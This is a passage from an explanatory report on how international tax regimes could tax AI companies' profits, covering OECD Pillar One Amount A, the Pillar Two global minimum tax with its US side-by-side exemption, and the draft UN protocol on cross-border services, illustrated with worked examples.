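The practical reason for the rule is that Amount A works badly if the countries that should provide relief stay out. If Z did not join, L could not tax any of the example company's profit for roughly the first two years, because the convention reduces a market country's share to the extent that a non-member is responsible for the relief. After that, the reduction continues only if the market country and the non-member have a tax treaty that protects business profit. L has no treaty with Z, so it could then tax its full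 share, and the company would pay tax twice on that share.

Governments came close to finishing the text. In May 2024 the Inclusive Framework's members were aiming to start signing by the end of June, according to the OECD (2024), but they missed that date. International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up pillar one agreement, OECD reveals* reports that only one member objected to the convention, and that its objection was about Amount B, a separate part of Pillar One that simplifies the pricing of marketing and distribution within a corporate group.

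However, agreement among negotiators could not solve the problem in the Senate. Rebecca Burch, a US Treasury official, said that Amount A "was never going to pass in the United States", according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). Other governments knew this and hesitated to finalise a deal that the US might never join. After the change of administration in 2025, the US withdrew its support, which effectively ended the negotiations.

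As of late 2026, the convention has not opened for signature. Inclusive Framework members chose to begin a new dialogue on taxing the digital economy instead of trying to revive the convention, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *TAX TAKE* (2026). The G7 finance ministers expect a progress report from the OECD by the end of the year. Framework members have since asked the OECD to plan how the work should continue, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

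Benjamin Angel, the European Commission's director for direct tax, told reporters in January that any agreement from the new talks would probably differ from the old one (Bloomberg Tax, *EU Sees Reopened OECD Digital Tax Talks Departing From Old Plan*, 2026). Burch wants the members to examine the evidence before they decide whether the existing rules are inadequate, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

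An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* (2026), criticizes the OECD for never explaining, in more than ten years, what problem needed solving. The criticism has some merit, since governments began by discussing digital companies and ended with a rule that would also cover makers of shoes and medicines. The problem is easier to state for sharing AI profits. L cannot tax any of the profit on what its customers spend, and Amount A does address that.

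### A small sum and a thousand pages

The $125 million is a small amount for L, equal to 1.25% of what its customers spend. By comparison, a 10% withholding tax on the telecoms firm's licence fee would raise $100 million from only a tenth of those sales. The amount is small because the convention leaves 75% of residual profit, and all of the routine return, under the old rules. One proposal for AI would reassign a larger share from the most profitable companies.

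Like all members, L would also have to withdraw any digital services tax, which is a national tax on the revenue of large online companies. A member that broke this commitment would lose its Amount A allocations. L also could not apply its own rule treating large online sales as a taxable presence, at least not to the companies that Amount A covers.

The other common criticism is that Pillar One is too complex. The convention, its explanatory statement and the accompanying documents come to about 1,000 pages, according to Deloitte's *OECD Pillar One* (2023), for rules that would apply to roughly a hundred companies.

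The OECD replies that poorer countries would have little of this to administer. A corporate group would file a single return, normally with its home country's tax authority, which would pass it on to the others. One company in the group would pay all the Amount A tax. Because the rules use formulas, officials in L would not have to argue about what a software licence is worth inside the group, and a panel could make binding decisions on any remaining disputes.

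This addresses the workload problem better than the revenue problem. L's revenue depends on how the company traces its sales, and L's officials would struggle to check whether $5 billion of sales through a foreign cloud provider went to customers in L or elsewhere. They could take part in a joint review or leave it to other market countries, whose interests would often match L's, but not always, because the company cannot trace the same sale to both L and R.

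The better defence of the small amount is that governments could raise the 25% later. Once they had accepted that a country may tax a company with no presence there, and had built a system for collecting the money, raising the percentage would be simpler than starting again. But the companies' home countries would still have to agree to the increase, and the original version lacked their consent.

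### Dividing all the profit, or taxing cash flow where customers are

Much of Pillar One's complexity comes from adding a new taxing right on top of the existing ones. Formula apportionment would replace the old rules. It treats a multinational as one company and divides its entire profit among countries by a formula, as American states do with profit earned inside the United States. The formula might use sales alone, or combine sales with payroll and assets. The prices that companies in the group charge each other would no longer affect the result. If all countries used the same formula, they would not need a separate system to relieve double taxation.

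Under a formula based only on sales, L would collect the $750 million worked out earlier, six times its revenue from Amount A. If the formula weighted sales, payroll and assets equally, L could tax only a third as much profit, because it has 5% of the company's sales but none of its staff or assets. It would collect $250 million in tax on $1 billion of profit.

Home countries have more reason to resist the sales formula than Amount A. Under the formula, H could tax only $30 billion of profit instead of $40 billion and would lose $2.1 billion a year, and Z would lose its whole tax base. Amount A costs H nothing as long as Z provides the relief. Countries would also have to agree on a single formula, since otherwise two of them could tax the same profit, but each would prefer the formula that favoured it. Even EU governments, which share a parliament and a court, could not agree on the version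 the European Commission proposed in 2011.

A destination-based cash-flow tax is another way to tax companies where their customers are. Each country taxes what businesses receive from customers in its territory, minus what they spend there on wages and supplies, and lets them deduct investment immediately. Imports are taxed and exports are exempt. Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed such a tax in 2016 and dropped it in 2017.

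A country can introduce this tax without a new treaty, although it might breach trade rules. A company gains nothing by moving its software rights to Z, because the tax depends on where the customers are. At 25%, L would collect $2.5 billion on its $10 billion of imported AI services, which looks far better than any version of Pillar One.

But that figure is not a tax on the company's profit. L would also stop taxing its exporters' foreign sales, and if its trade were balanced, the lost revenue would equal the revenue from imports. Standard theory also predicts that L's currency would rise until imports cost its residents about the same as before. In that case the AI company would receive as much as it did before the tax, and the burden would fall mainly on people in L who live on profits instead of wages. The tax protects well against profit shifting, but L would gain very little from a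 foreign company's AI profits.

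## Pillar Two: the global minimum tax

Pillar One never took effect, but Pillar Two, the other half of the deal, did. It sets a minimum tax rate of 15% on the profit that a large multinational reports in each country. By July 2026 more than 60 countries and territories had adopted its rules, Leigh Thomas reported for Reuters. The rules cover corporate groups with revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years, whatever their profit margin. OpenAI and Nvidia are far above that threshold, but a developer that loses money in every country owes no minimum tax.

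### How a group calculates the tax

For each country, the group divides the income tax it owes there by its accounting profit there, after adjusting both figures. If this effective rate is below the 15% minimum, the group owes a top-up tax at a rate equal to the difference. The example company owes no top-up tax in H, where it pays 21%. In Z, where it pays 5%, the top-up tax is the $2 billion a year calculated earlier.

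The group's separate calculation for each country matters a great deal because its average worldwide rate is 15.7%, so a 15% minimum on the average would raise nothing.

The top-up tax applies only to profit above an exclusion for staff and physical assets. The exclusion began at 10% of payroll and 8% of the value of tangible assets, and it falls to 5% of each over ten years, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *Revenue Effects of the Global Minimum Tax* (2021). It roughly approximates a routine return, so a country can still offer a low rate on part of a factory's profit. It shelters very little of the profit from software rights. If the example company has $100 million of payroll and $100 million of equipment in Z, the long-run exclusion is $10 million, which saves it $1 million of the $2 billion.

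AI companies could benefit more from the exclusion than software companies have, because they own so much equipment. Data centers in Z with a book value of $40 billion would let the company exclude $2 billion of profit and save $200 million a year in tax. The exclusion covers any profit the group reports in the same country, so the data centers would also reduce the tax on income from the software rights.

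### Z first, then H, then countries with staff and assets

Three rules determine which government collects the $2 billion. Z has the first claim, through a domestic top-up tax. If Z adopts one, its revenue from the company rises from $1 billion to $3 billion.

If Z does not collect the $2 billion, H can collect it from the parent company under the income inclusion rule. If H doesn't apply that rule, the right to collect passes down the chain of ownership to any country that applies it and is home to a holding company between the parent and the subsidiary in Z.

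The undertaxed profits rule is the last resort, and lets other countries where the group operates collect the tax from its local companies, for example by refusing them deductions. These countries divide the $2 billion, half by the number of employees the group has in each and half by the value of its tangible assets there.

Sales do not count at any stage. L has none of the company's staff or assets, so it would collect nothing even if it had enacted all three rules. If the company opened the small support office described earlier and employed 50 people there, out of its 10,000 in all the countries that apply the undertaxed profits rule, L's share would be about $5 million. L would collect this only if both Z and H had declined to collect.

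The convention for a 9% minimum mentioned earlier is also part of Pillar Two, and it does give the country a payment comes from the right to tax it. But it covers only payments between related companies, so it would not apply to the telecoms firm's licence fee or the subscriptions that people in L buy online.

### Why tax havens joined

Before the minimum tax, Z could attract profit by taxing it less than other countries did. A low rate no longer helps a foreign company if its home country collects the difference. Z can collect the $2 billion or leave it for H, and the company pays the same amount either way.

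Z also has little to fear from some of the profit leaving. At 15%, it collects more than its original $1 billion as long as the company keeps at least a third of the $20 billion there. Real havens have made much the same calculation. Barbados, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the United Arab Emirates all moved to charge a 15% top-up tax, as Fair Tax Foundation's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* notes. Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were relocating because of the increase, according to Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*

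Ireland, which taxed most companies at 12.5%, expects the top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027, around €900 per resident, and €3 billion a year over the longer term (The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026)). The tax succeeds in making companies pay, but it does much less to share the gains from AI, because the money goes first to the places where companies have already put their profit.

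### National laws in place of a treaty

None of this required countries to ratify a treaty. The Inclusive Framework published model rules in December 2021, and governments that adopted them wrote them into their own law. A later agreement, the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), calls this a "common approach". Countries don't have to adopt the rules, but those that do must follow the model, and every member must accept other members' use of them. Members also review each other's laws. A domestic top-up tax that passes the review takes priority over the other two rules.

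Liechtenstein shows how this works for a small country. It introduced the minimum tax in January 2024, and in July 2026 its government proposed changes to keep the law in line with the latest version of the international rules. According to the government's *Bericht und Antrag der Regierung an den Landtag des Fürstentums Liechtenstein* (2026), other countries will then continue to recognise Liechtenstein's tax, so it can collect the money itself instead of losing it to them.

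Enacting the minimum tax through national laws avoided the problem that stopped Pillar One, whose convention needed American ratification. It also let governments start at different times. The drawback is that a parliament can undo its tax by an ordinary vote, and negotiators can change the rules for everyone by agreeing on new guidance. Liechtenstein's bill would let its government adopt future exemptions by ordinance. The European Union's minimum tax directive already refers to exemptions agreed at the OECD, so the European Commission could argue that accepting a large exemption did not require the unanimous vote that EU tax law normally does.

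### The exemption for American companies

That large exemption was for groups with American parent companies. The Biden administration revived the negotiations in 2021 and at first supported a rate of 21%, but Congress never adopted the agreed rules. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States.

The United States objected mainly to the undertaxed profits rule. France, for example, could use it to collect tax on an American company's profit in a tax haven, or even in the United States, if other governments had taxed that profit too lightly. Republicans in Congress called this extraterritorial and drafted a retaliatory tax, known as section 899, on American income paid to residents of countries that used the rule. Vella (2025) points out in *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation* that the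 United States was going back on its 2021 commitment to accept other members' use of the rules.

The G7 countries gave way on 28 June 2025, agreeing to exempt American groups from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. On 5 January 2026, all 147 members of the Inclusive Framework accepted a detailed version of the agreement. They called it a "side-by-side" system because the American minimum tax would operate alongside the international one.

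In principle, the exemption is open to any country that has an adequate minimum tax on both domestic and foreign profit and gives credit for other countries' domestic top-up taxes. When the OECD published its list of qualifying countries in January, only the United States was on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026). Other governments may apply in 2027 or 2028.

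American groups must still pay a domestic top-up tax when they report profit in a country that charges one. *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, counts 46 jurisdictions that charged the tax by January, including most of those with low or no company tax. Under the agreement, other countries won't recognise a country's top-up tax if it exempts American groups.

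American companies also pay a US minimum tax on their foreign profit. The rate is 12.6%, with a credit for 90% of the foreign tax paid, so a foreign rate of 14% reduces it to zero. Unlike Pillar Two, the tax is calculated on a group's combined foreign profit, so high taxes in one country can make up for low taxes in another.

Suppose H is the United States. If Z charges a domestic top-up tax, the exemption makes no difference. If Z doesn't, H charges 12.6% of $20 billion, or $2.52 billion, subtracts $0.9 billion for the tax paid in Z, and collects $1.62 billion. If the company also earned $20 billion in a country that taxed it at 25%, its average foreign rate would be 15% and H would collect nothing.

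| Situation | Extra tax under the original rules | Extra tax if H is the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z charges a domestic top-up tax | $2.0 billion, to Z | $2.0 billion, to Z |
| Z does not | $2.0 billion, to H | $1.62 billion, to H |
| Z does not, and the company earns another $20 billion taxed at 25% | $2.0 billion, to H | none |

The exemption also protects profit that a company earns in the United States itself. If tax credits reduced the company's rate in H from 21% to 12%, it would fall three percentage points short of the 15% global minimum on $40 billion, or up to $1.2 billion. Under the original rules, countries where the company had staff and assets could have collected that amount. They no longer can, although a separate American minimum tax of 15% on large companies' reported profits may recover some of it.

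### Whether the system survived

Bruegel concludes that the minimum tax survived in an altered and lopsided form, and that it might have collapsed without a deal. The Fair Tax Foundation, a British group that certifies companies' tax conduct, takes a similar view and expects the United States to lose the most revenue. In the example, H loses the $1.62 billion it would otherwise have collected, because it must give credit for Z's top-up tax.

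RegFollower quotes Alex Cobham of the Tax Justice Network calling the deal "an alarming subjugation of state sovereignty", and cites his organisation's estimates that tax abuse by American firms costs France $14 billion a year, Germany $16 billion and the UK $9 billion. Those figures are a poor guide to what the exemption itself costs. Even under the original rules, France could have collected a top-up tax on an American firm's profit in a haven only if neither the haven, nor the United States, nor the home country of any holding company in between had already done so.

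Cobham's claim about who benefits is better supported. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet are all American, so the exemption applies to most of the companies that an AI tax agreement would need to cover. Whether these companies pay the 15% minimum now depends mainly on whether tax havens continue to charge it.

The deal gives havens a new reason to repeal their top-up taxes. If Z repealed its tax, a company from a country that applies the income inclusion rule would save nothing, but an American company would save $380 million a year in the example, or the full $2 billion if its other foreign profit bore enough tax. A haven that hosts companies from many countries would probably not give up so much revenue to please the American ones. One that hosts mainly American companies might, if it valued their presence more than the revenue.

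Members of the Inclusive Framework have promised to review the system by 2029. They will look for companies that have moved their headquarters to exempt countries, and for growing profits in tax havens without domestic top-up taxes. They have promised to act on any substantial risk they find, but have not agreed how. Any consensus would have to include the United States.

The evidence so far suggests that the system survived, since most havens have adopted the tax and begun to earn money from it. But it survived because the other countries gave up the rules that let them tax American companies without the cooperation of a haven or the US government. A future agreement on AI profits would be exposed to the same kind of pressure.

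### What the minimum has raised

The OECD's revenue forecasts have fallen since 2023. In January of that year it expected about $220 billion a year, up from its 2020 estimate of $150 billion (International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD*). The OECD (2024) lowered the figure to between $155 billion and $192 billion. A new forecast in July 2026, accounting for the American exemption, is $91 billion to $155 billion (EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026)).

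On the same day, the OECD published its first estimate based on what companies did after the tax began. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compares multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the rules took effect in 2024. The two groups should be similar except that only the larger companies are subject to the tax, so a difference that appears in 2024 is probably due to it.

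| Estimate | Extra revenue per year | Share of world company tax revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast, January 2023 | $220 billion | 9% |
| Forecast, January 2024 | $155–192 billion | 6.5–8.1% |
| Forecast, July 2026, with the American exemption | $91–155 billion | 3.2–5.4% |
| Estimate for 2024 from company accounts | $90–124 billion | 2.4–3.4% |

The last two percentages must be based on different totals for global corporate tax revenue, since $91 billion is 3.2% in one case and $90 billion is 2.4% in the other. The dollar amounts are a better comparison, and by that measure the first year came close to the new forecast.

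The middle of the OECD's forecast range fell by 29% between 2024 and 2026. The Fair Tax Foundation had predicted a drop of 25–30% after the side-by-side deal, and cites Dutch and British assessments that put the deal's impact at 26% and 30%. But the OECD also changed its data and its model, and allowed for countries that have not adopted the tax, so the deal's exemption does not account for the whole drop.

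EY reports that effective tax rates at the covered companies rose by one to two percentage points in 2024. The study found no statistically significant reduction in investment or employment. One year is too short to tell whether the tax reduces either, because companies often commit to large investments well in advance. The revenue estimate also extrapolates from companies near the €750 million threshold to companies hundreds of times larger, which may respond quite differently.

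Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, argues that the tax has raised little for such a complicated system. Michel, who directs tax policy at the free-market Cato Institute, says that first-year revenue was about a third of the 2023 projection. This is correct when comparing percentages, but in dollars, revenue was about half the projection. He also calculates that a 1.7-point increase in effective tax rates would eventually reduce investment by about 8%. He bases this calculation on general estimates of how tax affects investment, and the result fits poorly with his own observation that the exclusion for payroll and assets currently shields new physical investment.

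Effective tax rates rose most for companies whose home country applied an income inclusion rule, so he argues that each country could have taxed its own multinationals without a global system. That might work for a while, but a country acting alone would give its companies a reason to move their headquarters abroad. *Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms* (2022), which models a global minimum tax, finds that even a coordinated one may push some headquarters towards havens. The undertaxed profits rule was supposed to deal with such moves, since a company could not escape it by moving its parent to Z.

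Michel also infers from the study that exempting American groups did not weaken the minimum tax much, because those groups' taxes rose less in 2024 than those of the full sample. The inference is weak, since the OECD itself suggests that a temporary exemption explains part of the difference.

### Profit shifting below a 15% floor

The OECD (2026) expects the minimum tax to reduce profit shifting by between 22.6% and 44.6%, but says this may take time. The first-year study did not test this forecast. *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (2025) simulates the tax using Slovak tax records and estimates that it will raise Slovakia's company tax revenue by about 4%, or €117 million.

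A 15% floor does not end profit shifting, a result the 2022 model also produced. Before the minimum, reporting $20 billion of profit in Z instead of H saved the example company 16 percentage points of tax, or $3.2 billion a year. With the minimum, the company still saves six points, or $1.2 billion a year. A higher floor would reduce the saving further, but any profit that moved back would go to H, not L.

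Vella thinks this weakness is part of the design. Companies can move their activities and software rights much more easily than their customers. As long as countries tax profit where companies locate those activities and rights, governments have a reason to compete for them, and the minimum only limits that competition. He would prefer to tax companies where their customers are, and argues that the minimum has made this change less likely.

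The history partly supports this. France and Germany proposed the minimum as an alternative to proposals for moving taxing rights to market countries, and negotiators later combined the two as separate pillars. Vella also expects that, without the minimum, tax competition would eventually have forced governments to abandon the old system and tax by customer location, as many American states came to do.

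Pillar Two also creates a technical obstacle to the destination-based cash-flow tax described earlier. That tax exempts exports, so a large exporter in a country that adopted it in place of a profit tax could have an effective rate below 15%, and other countries could then collect a top-up tax on its profit. Market countries that want a share of AI profits therefore have some reason to regret the success of Pillar Two, although it is hard to know whether they would have won a larger share without it.

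### Tax credits and contractual guarantees

Companies are complying with the rules, but some are also restructuring to get around their purpose, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026). Governments can help these companies by returning part of the tax in another form.

The global minimum tax reduces the benefit of some tax credits more than others. Suppose a subsidiary earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 15%, the global minimum rate, and receives a $50 million research credit. If it can use the credit only to reduce its tax, its effective rate falls to 10%. Ignoring the exclusion for payroll and assets, it then faces a $50 million top-up tax, which cancels the whole benefit. If the government would pay the credit in cash to a company that owed no tax, the credit counts as income rather than as a reduction in tax. The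 subsidiary then has $150 million of tax on $1.05 billion of income, and the top-up tax is only $7.5 million.

The January 2026 agreement created a more generous category of incentives, which are treated as tax the company has paid, so the subsidiary could keep the full $50 million. An incentive qualifies only if it depends on the company's spending or on the amount of physical goods it produces. The amount treated this way is capped at 5.5% of the company's payroll or depreciation in the country, whichever is greater, or at 1% of the value of its tangible assets there. Under the 5.5% cap, the subsidiary would need around $910 million of payroll or depreciation to keep the full $50 million.

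This does not protect Z's 5% rate on software income, because that incentive depends on profit instead of spending. It could be valuable for data centers, because processors lose their value quickly. If a company buys $10 billion of processors and writes them off evenly over five years, it has $2 billion of depreciation and can protect up to $110 million of incentives each year.

Bruegel regrets that negotiators adopted this change without a full assessment of its effects. It expects the United States to benefit most, because most American credits only reduce a company's tax bill. Many poorer countries cannot afford to pay credits in cash. The original rules gave them a good reason to refuse tax breaks, since another government would collect the tax they gave up. Investors can now press them for the incentives that the new rules protect.

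Some governments have already promised low taxes by contract. *Inclusive Framework Agreement on the Global Minimum Tax*, from the Canadian policy institute IISD, warns about fiscal stabilisation clauses, which guarantee that an investor's tax terms will not change. These clauses are common in mining, and a company planning an expensive data center could ask for one too.

Suppose L had guaranteed the example company a 5% tax rate for twenty years on a $1 billion data center that earns $200 million a year. After a long-run exclusion of $50 million, the top-up tax on the remaining $150 million is $15 million. If L charges it, the company may claim compensation for breach of contract. If L does not, H collects the $15 million under the income inclusion rule, and L has given up revenue without saving the company anything. If the company had an American parent, it might avoid the extra tax altogether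 by averaging its profit in L with profit from higher-tax countries.

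## The UN tax convention and its protocol on cross-border services

African governments were looking for another place to negotiate well before the minimum tax took effect. In October 2021, Nigeria and Kenya were among the four members of the Inclusive Framework that refused to endorse the two-pillar deal. In 2022 Nigeria, acting for the 54 African states, proposed that the UN General Assembly open its own talks on international tax, and the Assembly agreed that December. The Assembly suited African governments because every country has one vote and African states make up more than a quarter of its members.

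They objected to the rules as well as the forum. In United Nations' *(12th meeting)* (2026), an automatic transcript of an August 2026 session, the African Union complains that foreign companies can now supply African markets without the physical presence on which tax rules rely. The African Tax Administration Forum, which represents the continent's tax authorities, told delegates to stop calling the treatment of digital services in existing treaties a gap, because it was a deliberate choice about who may tax.

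In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 125 to 48, with nine abstentions, to start work on a convention. Most OECD countries voted against. In December 2024 the Assembly approved the terms of reference by 119 votes to nine, with 43 abstentions, and most EU countries abstained rather than voting against.

The United States withdrew from the negotiations on 3 February 2025, the first day of the negotiating committee's organisational session. Its delegation called the project an overreach and said the US would reject any outcome.

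### A convention with protocols attached

The mandate requires a framework convention and two protocols. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes the convention as an umbrella and the protocols as rules negotiated alongside it. The convention contains general commitments and sets up a conference of member countries, which can adopt more protocols later. One of the two protocols must deal with "income derived from the provision of cross-border services" (UN Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, *Workstream II Co-Leads' Draft Issues Note*, 2025). The UN negotiating committee chose tax disputes as the subject of the other. That protocol would help tax authorities agree on prices in advance, audit a company together or settle a case in which two of them have taxed the same income.

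The convention alone would not let L tax anything. Article 5 of the July 2026 draft calls for a fair allocation of taxing rights that takes account of where markets, revenue, users and data are, with or without physical presence. L plainly has a claim under that description, but the article contains no tax rate and overrides no treaty. Under an earlier version, countries were to renegotiate treaties that conflicted with it. The July text dropped this, and the African Group concluded that no commitment was left, according to Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026). Another article would let L ask a treaty partner to renegotiate, and the partner would have to negotiate in good faith and without undue delay but could still refuse to change the treaty.

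The committee has nine sessions to finish its work. The sixth opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and should end on 11 December, with three more to follow in 2027 and final texts due at the General Assembly that September (EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026)). Its outcome is not yet known. Delegates spent the fourth and fifth days on harmful tax practices, disputes and information exchange. At the end of the first week Ireland, speaking for all 27 EU members, asked for optional protocols and a convention that complements the existing system, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a running log of the talks. The EU had made much the same request in August.

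### Which services, and which country

L could gain a taxing right under the services protocol. The first complete draft, published on 20 July 2026, covers three kinds of income: automated digital services, insurance premiums, and fees for almost any other service except an employee's work. Both the provider's home country and the country where the income arises may tax each kind, but the latter may tax the gross payment only up to a maximum rate. The draft leaves all the maximum rates blank.

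Under the draft, a country can tax income from cross-border services even if the provider has no office or staff there. For automated digital services, the right to tax depends first on where the consumer lives, then on where the end users are, and then on where the user data comes from. For other services, it depends on where people physically do the work, where the consumer lives, and where the payer lives or can deduct the payment from taxable profit.

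If the order of these tests is a strict ranking, the place of work will always decide which country can tax ordinary services, because somebody always does the work somewhere. A customer's country would then get nothing from a service that staff abroad provide remotely, although letting it tax such services was supposed to be the point. Both ICTD and Miranda Stewart, a professor at New York University, raised this problem in August, according to United Nations' *(14th meeting)* (2026), another automatic transcript. If the order isn't a ranking, two or three countries could tax the same payment.

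Much of the draft comes from articles on services that the UN had already been adding to its model treaty. Article 12A, from 2017, covers fees for technical, managerial and consultancy services, and Article 12B, from 2021, covers automated digital services. In 2025 the UN added a broader article, 12AA. The UN Tax Committee's *Taxation issues related to the digitalized and globalized economy* (2024) describes the proposal it grew out of as a merger of Article 12A with an older article on independent professionals.

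| Rule | Services | Main link to the taxing country | What it can tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Model Article 12A | Technical, managerial and consultancy | Payer lives there | Gross payment |
| UN Model Article 12B | Automated digital | Payer lives there | Gross payment, or part of the profit if the provider chooses |
| UN Model Article 12AA | Services in general | Payer lives there | Gross payment |
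| Draft protocol | Automated digital, insurance and services in general | Payer, consumer, users, data or place of work, depending on the service | Gross payment, or part of the profit if the provider chooses |

The model's articles take effect only when two countries put them in a treaty and agree on a rate. A protocol could apply one rule among all its members at once, as the Multilateral Instrument did for treaty abuse.

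### Subscriptions, programming interfaces and licences

The draft defines an automated digital service as one that a company provides over an electronic network with minimal human involvement. A chatbot subscription easily meets this definition, so if a student in L pays $20 a month for one, L may tax the payment because the consumer lives there. The official who led the drafting told delegates that AI agents also appeared to qualify. But she thought the general rule for services would cover advice that a law firm in H writes with the help of AI for a client in L. Under a strict ranking, L could then tax the payment for the chatbot but not the payment for the legal advice, even if an AI system wrote most of the advice.

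The African Group proposed changing the definition to "no or minimal" human involvement, so that it would cover fully autonomous systems, and asked to add AI services to the list of examples. Russia supported naming AI in the text. Jamaica preferred to hand the subject to a technical group, because anything delegates wrote about AI now would soon be out of date. In March, the officials coordinating digital work for the UN's separate committee of tax experts had similarly confirmed that the definition in Article 12B would need a review (RegFollower).

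Access to a model through its programming interface is probably an automated digital service too, since the list of examples includes cloud computing. As under Pillar One, it is harder to determine whether the consumer is the firm in H that sells a tutoring app or the students in L who use it. If the firm is the consumer, its payment to the AI company arises in H, and L can tax only what the students pay for the app. If the students are the consumers, L may also be able to tax part of the firm's payment to the AI company. The draft does not define "consumer", and several delegations asked for a definition.

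The draft protocol is meant to exclude licence fees. It excludes royalties, as defined in any existing treaty between the two countries, according to United Nations *(13th meeting)* (2026). The $1 billion that the telecoms firm pays to copy and adapt the example company's model would therefore remain under L's ordinary treaty with H. But the exclusion may not work. NFTC (2026), from the National Foreign Trade Council, which represents American companies, points out that the draft removes royalties from the digital article but not from the general one, which covers payment for "any service". A licence fee could therefore be covered by the protocol by accident.

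The protocol would cover the fee that a cloud company charges a customer in L for using Nvidia's chips, but not Nvidia's profit on selling the chips, because chips are goods.

### Five per cent of the payment, or a share of the profit

Suppose the protocol caps the tax rate on automated digital services at 5%. *Submission Related to Workstream 1* (Latif, 2026), a proposal from the University of Nairobi, suggests this ceiling, along with 12% for professional services. At 5% on $10 billion of payments, L would collect $500 million a year, four times its revenue from Amount A. If the tax did not apply to the telecoms firm's licence fee, L would collect $450 million.

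The example company makes $3 billion of profit on its sales in L, so the tax takes about 17% of that profit. A competitor with the same sales and a 10% margin would lose half its profit. One with a 5% margin would lose all of it, and one that made a loss would still owe $500 million. This is the main objection to taxing gross payments. For example, if half of OpenAI's $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 had come from countries that charged 5%, it would have owed them $250 million despite its large loss.

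For L, the same feature is an advantage, because L would not have to wait years for a developer to become profitable or check how much profit the company had reported in Z. The African Group argues that countries need gross taxation in practice if they cannot realistically enforce rules on net profit. The Independent Commission for the Reform of International Corporate Taxation, a group of economists and former officials, wants meaningful rates, and told delegates that automated services tend to be much more profitable than services that need people. This claim is fair for online advertising but does not currently fit AI developers well.

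To meet the objection, the draft lets a company choose to pay tax on its profit instead, at L's normal rate. Its profit in L would then be a "reasonable allocation" of its profit from the business, taking into account L's share of revenue, but there is no agreement yet on what counts as reasonable.

Article 12B uses a fixed formula that taxes 30% of the profit local sales would earn at the company's overall margin. According to RegFollower, this is the margin of the whole group or of its digital services segment, so the group cannot lower it by moving profit between subsidiaries. For the example company, the taxable amount is 30% of $3 billion, or $900 million, and L's 25% tax on that is $225 million. If a reasonable allocation meant the full $3 billion, L could charge $750 million.

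| Method | Tax in L on the example company | Tax in L on a company with the same sales and no profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of gross payments | $500 million | $500 million |
| Article 12B's profit formula | $225 million | none |
| Full share of profit by sales | $750 million | none |

Because the company chooses, L would receive whichever amount was lower. At these rates, the company would choose net taxation if the allocation gave L less than two-thirds of the $3 billion. An option that negotiators added to protect loss-making companies could therefore reduce the tax paid by the most profitable ones.

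ICTD's *The UN tax convention draft protocol on cross border services* identifies two other ways a company could reduce its tax. The draft switches to net taxation when a company has employees in the country, and then taxes only the income those employees produce. A company with the small support office described earlier, which makes $100,000 of profit, might therefore owe $25,000 instead of $500 million. ICTD doubts that the drafters intended this. The draft also counts only the profit of the company that makes the sale, not that of its whole group. If a subsidiary made the $10 billion of sales, paid most of its income to Z as royalties and kept a 2% margin, L could tax at most $200 million of profit and would collect at most $50 million.

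Both problems are fairly simple to fix. South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, suggests using Article 12B's formula as a starting point and adding a rule against manipulating the net calculation. In its *Submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026), the Tax Justice Network calls for more work on using a formula to divide net profit.

### Who bears the cost

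If H joined the protocol, it would have to credit L's tax against its own. H's 21% tax on the $3 billion comes to $630 million, so it could credit the full $500 million and keep $130 million. The company would pay no more than before, and L's revenue would come entirely from H's treasury.

The credit works less well for companies with thin margins. The competitor that earns 10% has $1 billion of profit in L and owes H $210 million on it, so H credits only that amount and the company bears the remaining $290 million of L's tax. A company with a loss gets no credit, and the draft does not let it save the unused credit for a later year. NFTC also notes that many countries, including the United States, refuse to credit taxes that are not income taxes, while the draft would cover digital services taxes and several others.

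A company that has to bear the tax itself may pass it on to its customers. Some contracts guarantee the seller a fixed amount after tax. Under such a contract, customers in L would have to pay about $10.53 billion to leave the example company with its $10 billion, and L's government would in effect collect $526 million from its own residents. Without such a clause, the result depends on the market. If it cost nothing to serve one more customer, a 5% tax on revenue would not change the most profitable price. But every answer from an AI model uses computing power, so some increase in price is likely, and the increase would be larger if competition had already pushed prices close to cost. ICTD points out that most large exporting countries give no credit for taxes on remote services unless a treaty requires it. By requiring a credit, the protocol could protect L's customers as well as the company.

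Withholding is also impractical for sales to individuals. A telecoms firm or a bank can deduct 5% from an invoice and send it to the government, but someone paying for a chatbot with a card cannot reasonably do so. If individuals accounted for half of the sales in L, withholding by business customers alone would raise $250 million.

L could make the card companies deduct the tax, although they don't always know what a payment is for. It could more easily require the AI company to register, declare its sales to individuals and pay the tax itself, as many countries already require foreign sellers to do for value-added tax. The draft allows for this because it covers digital services taxes, which the seller normally pays. NFTC objects that companies with millions of customers would have to work out where each one lives, and asks for an exemption for small transactions. Exempting each small payment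 would leave nearly all consumer subscriptions untaxed. A threshold based on a company's total sales in the country would exempt small firms but still tax subscriptions sold by large ones.

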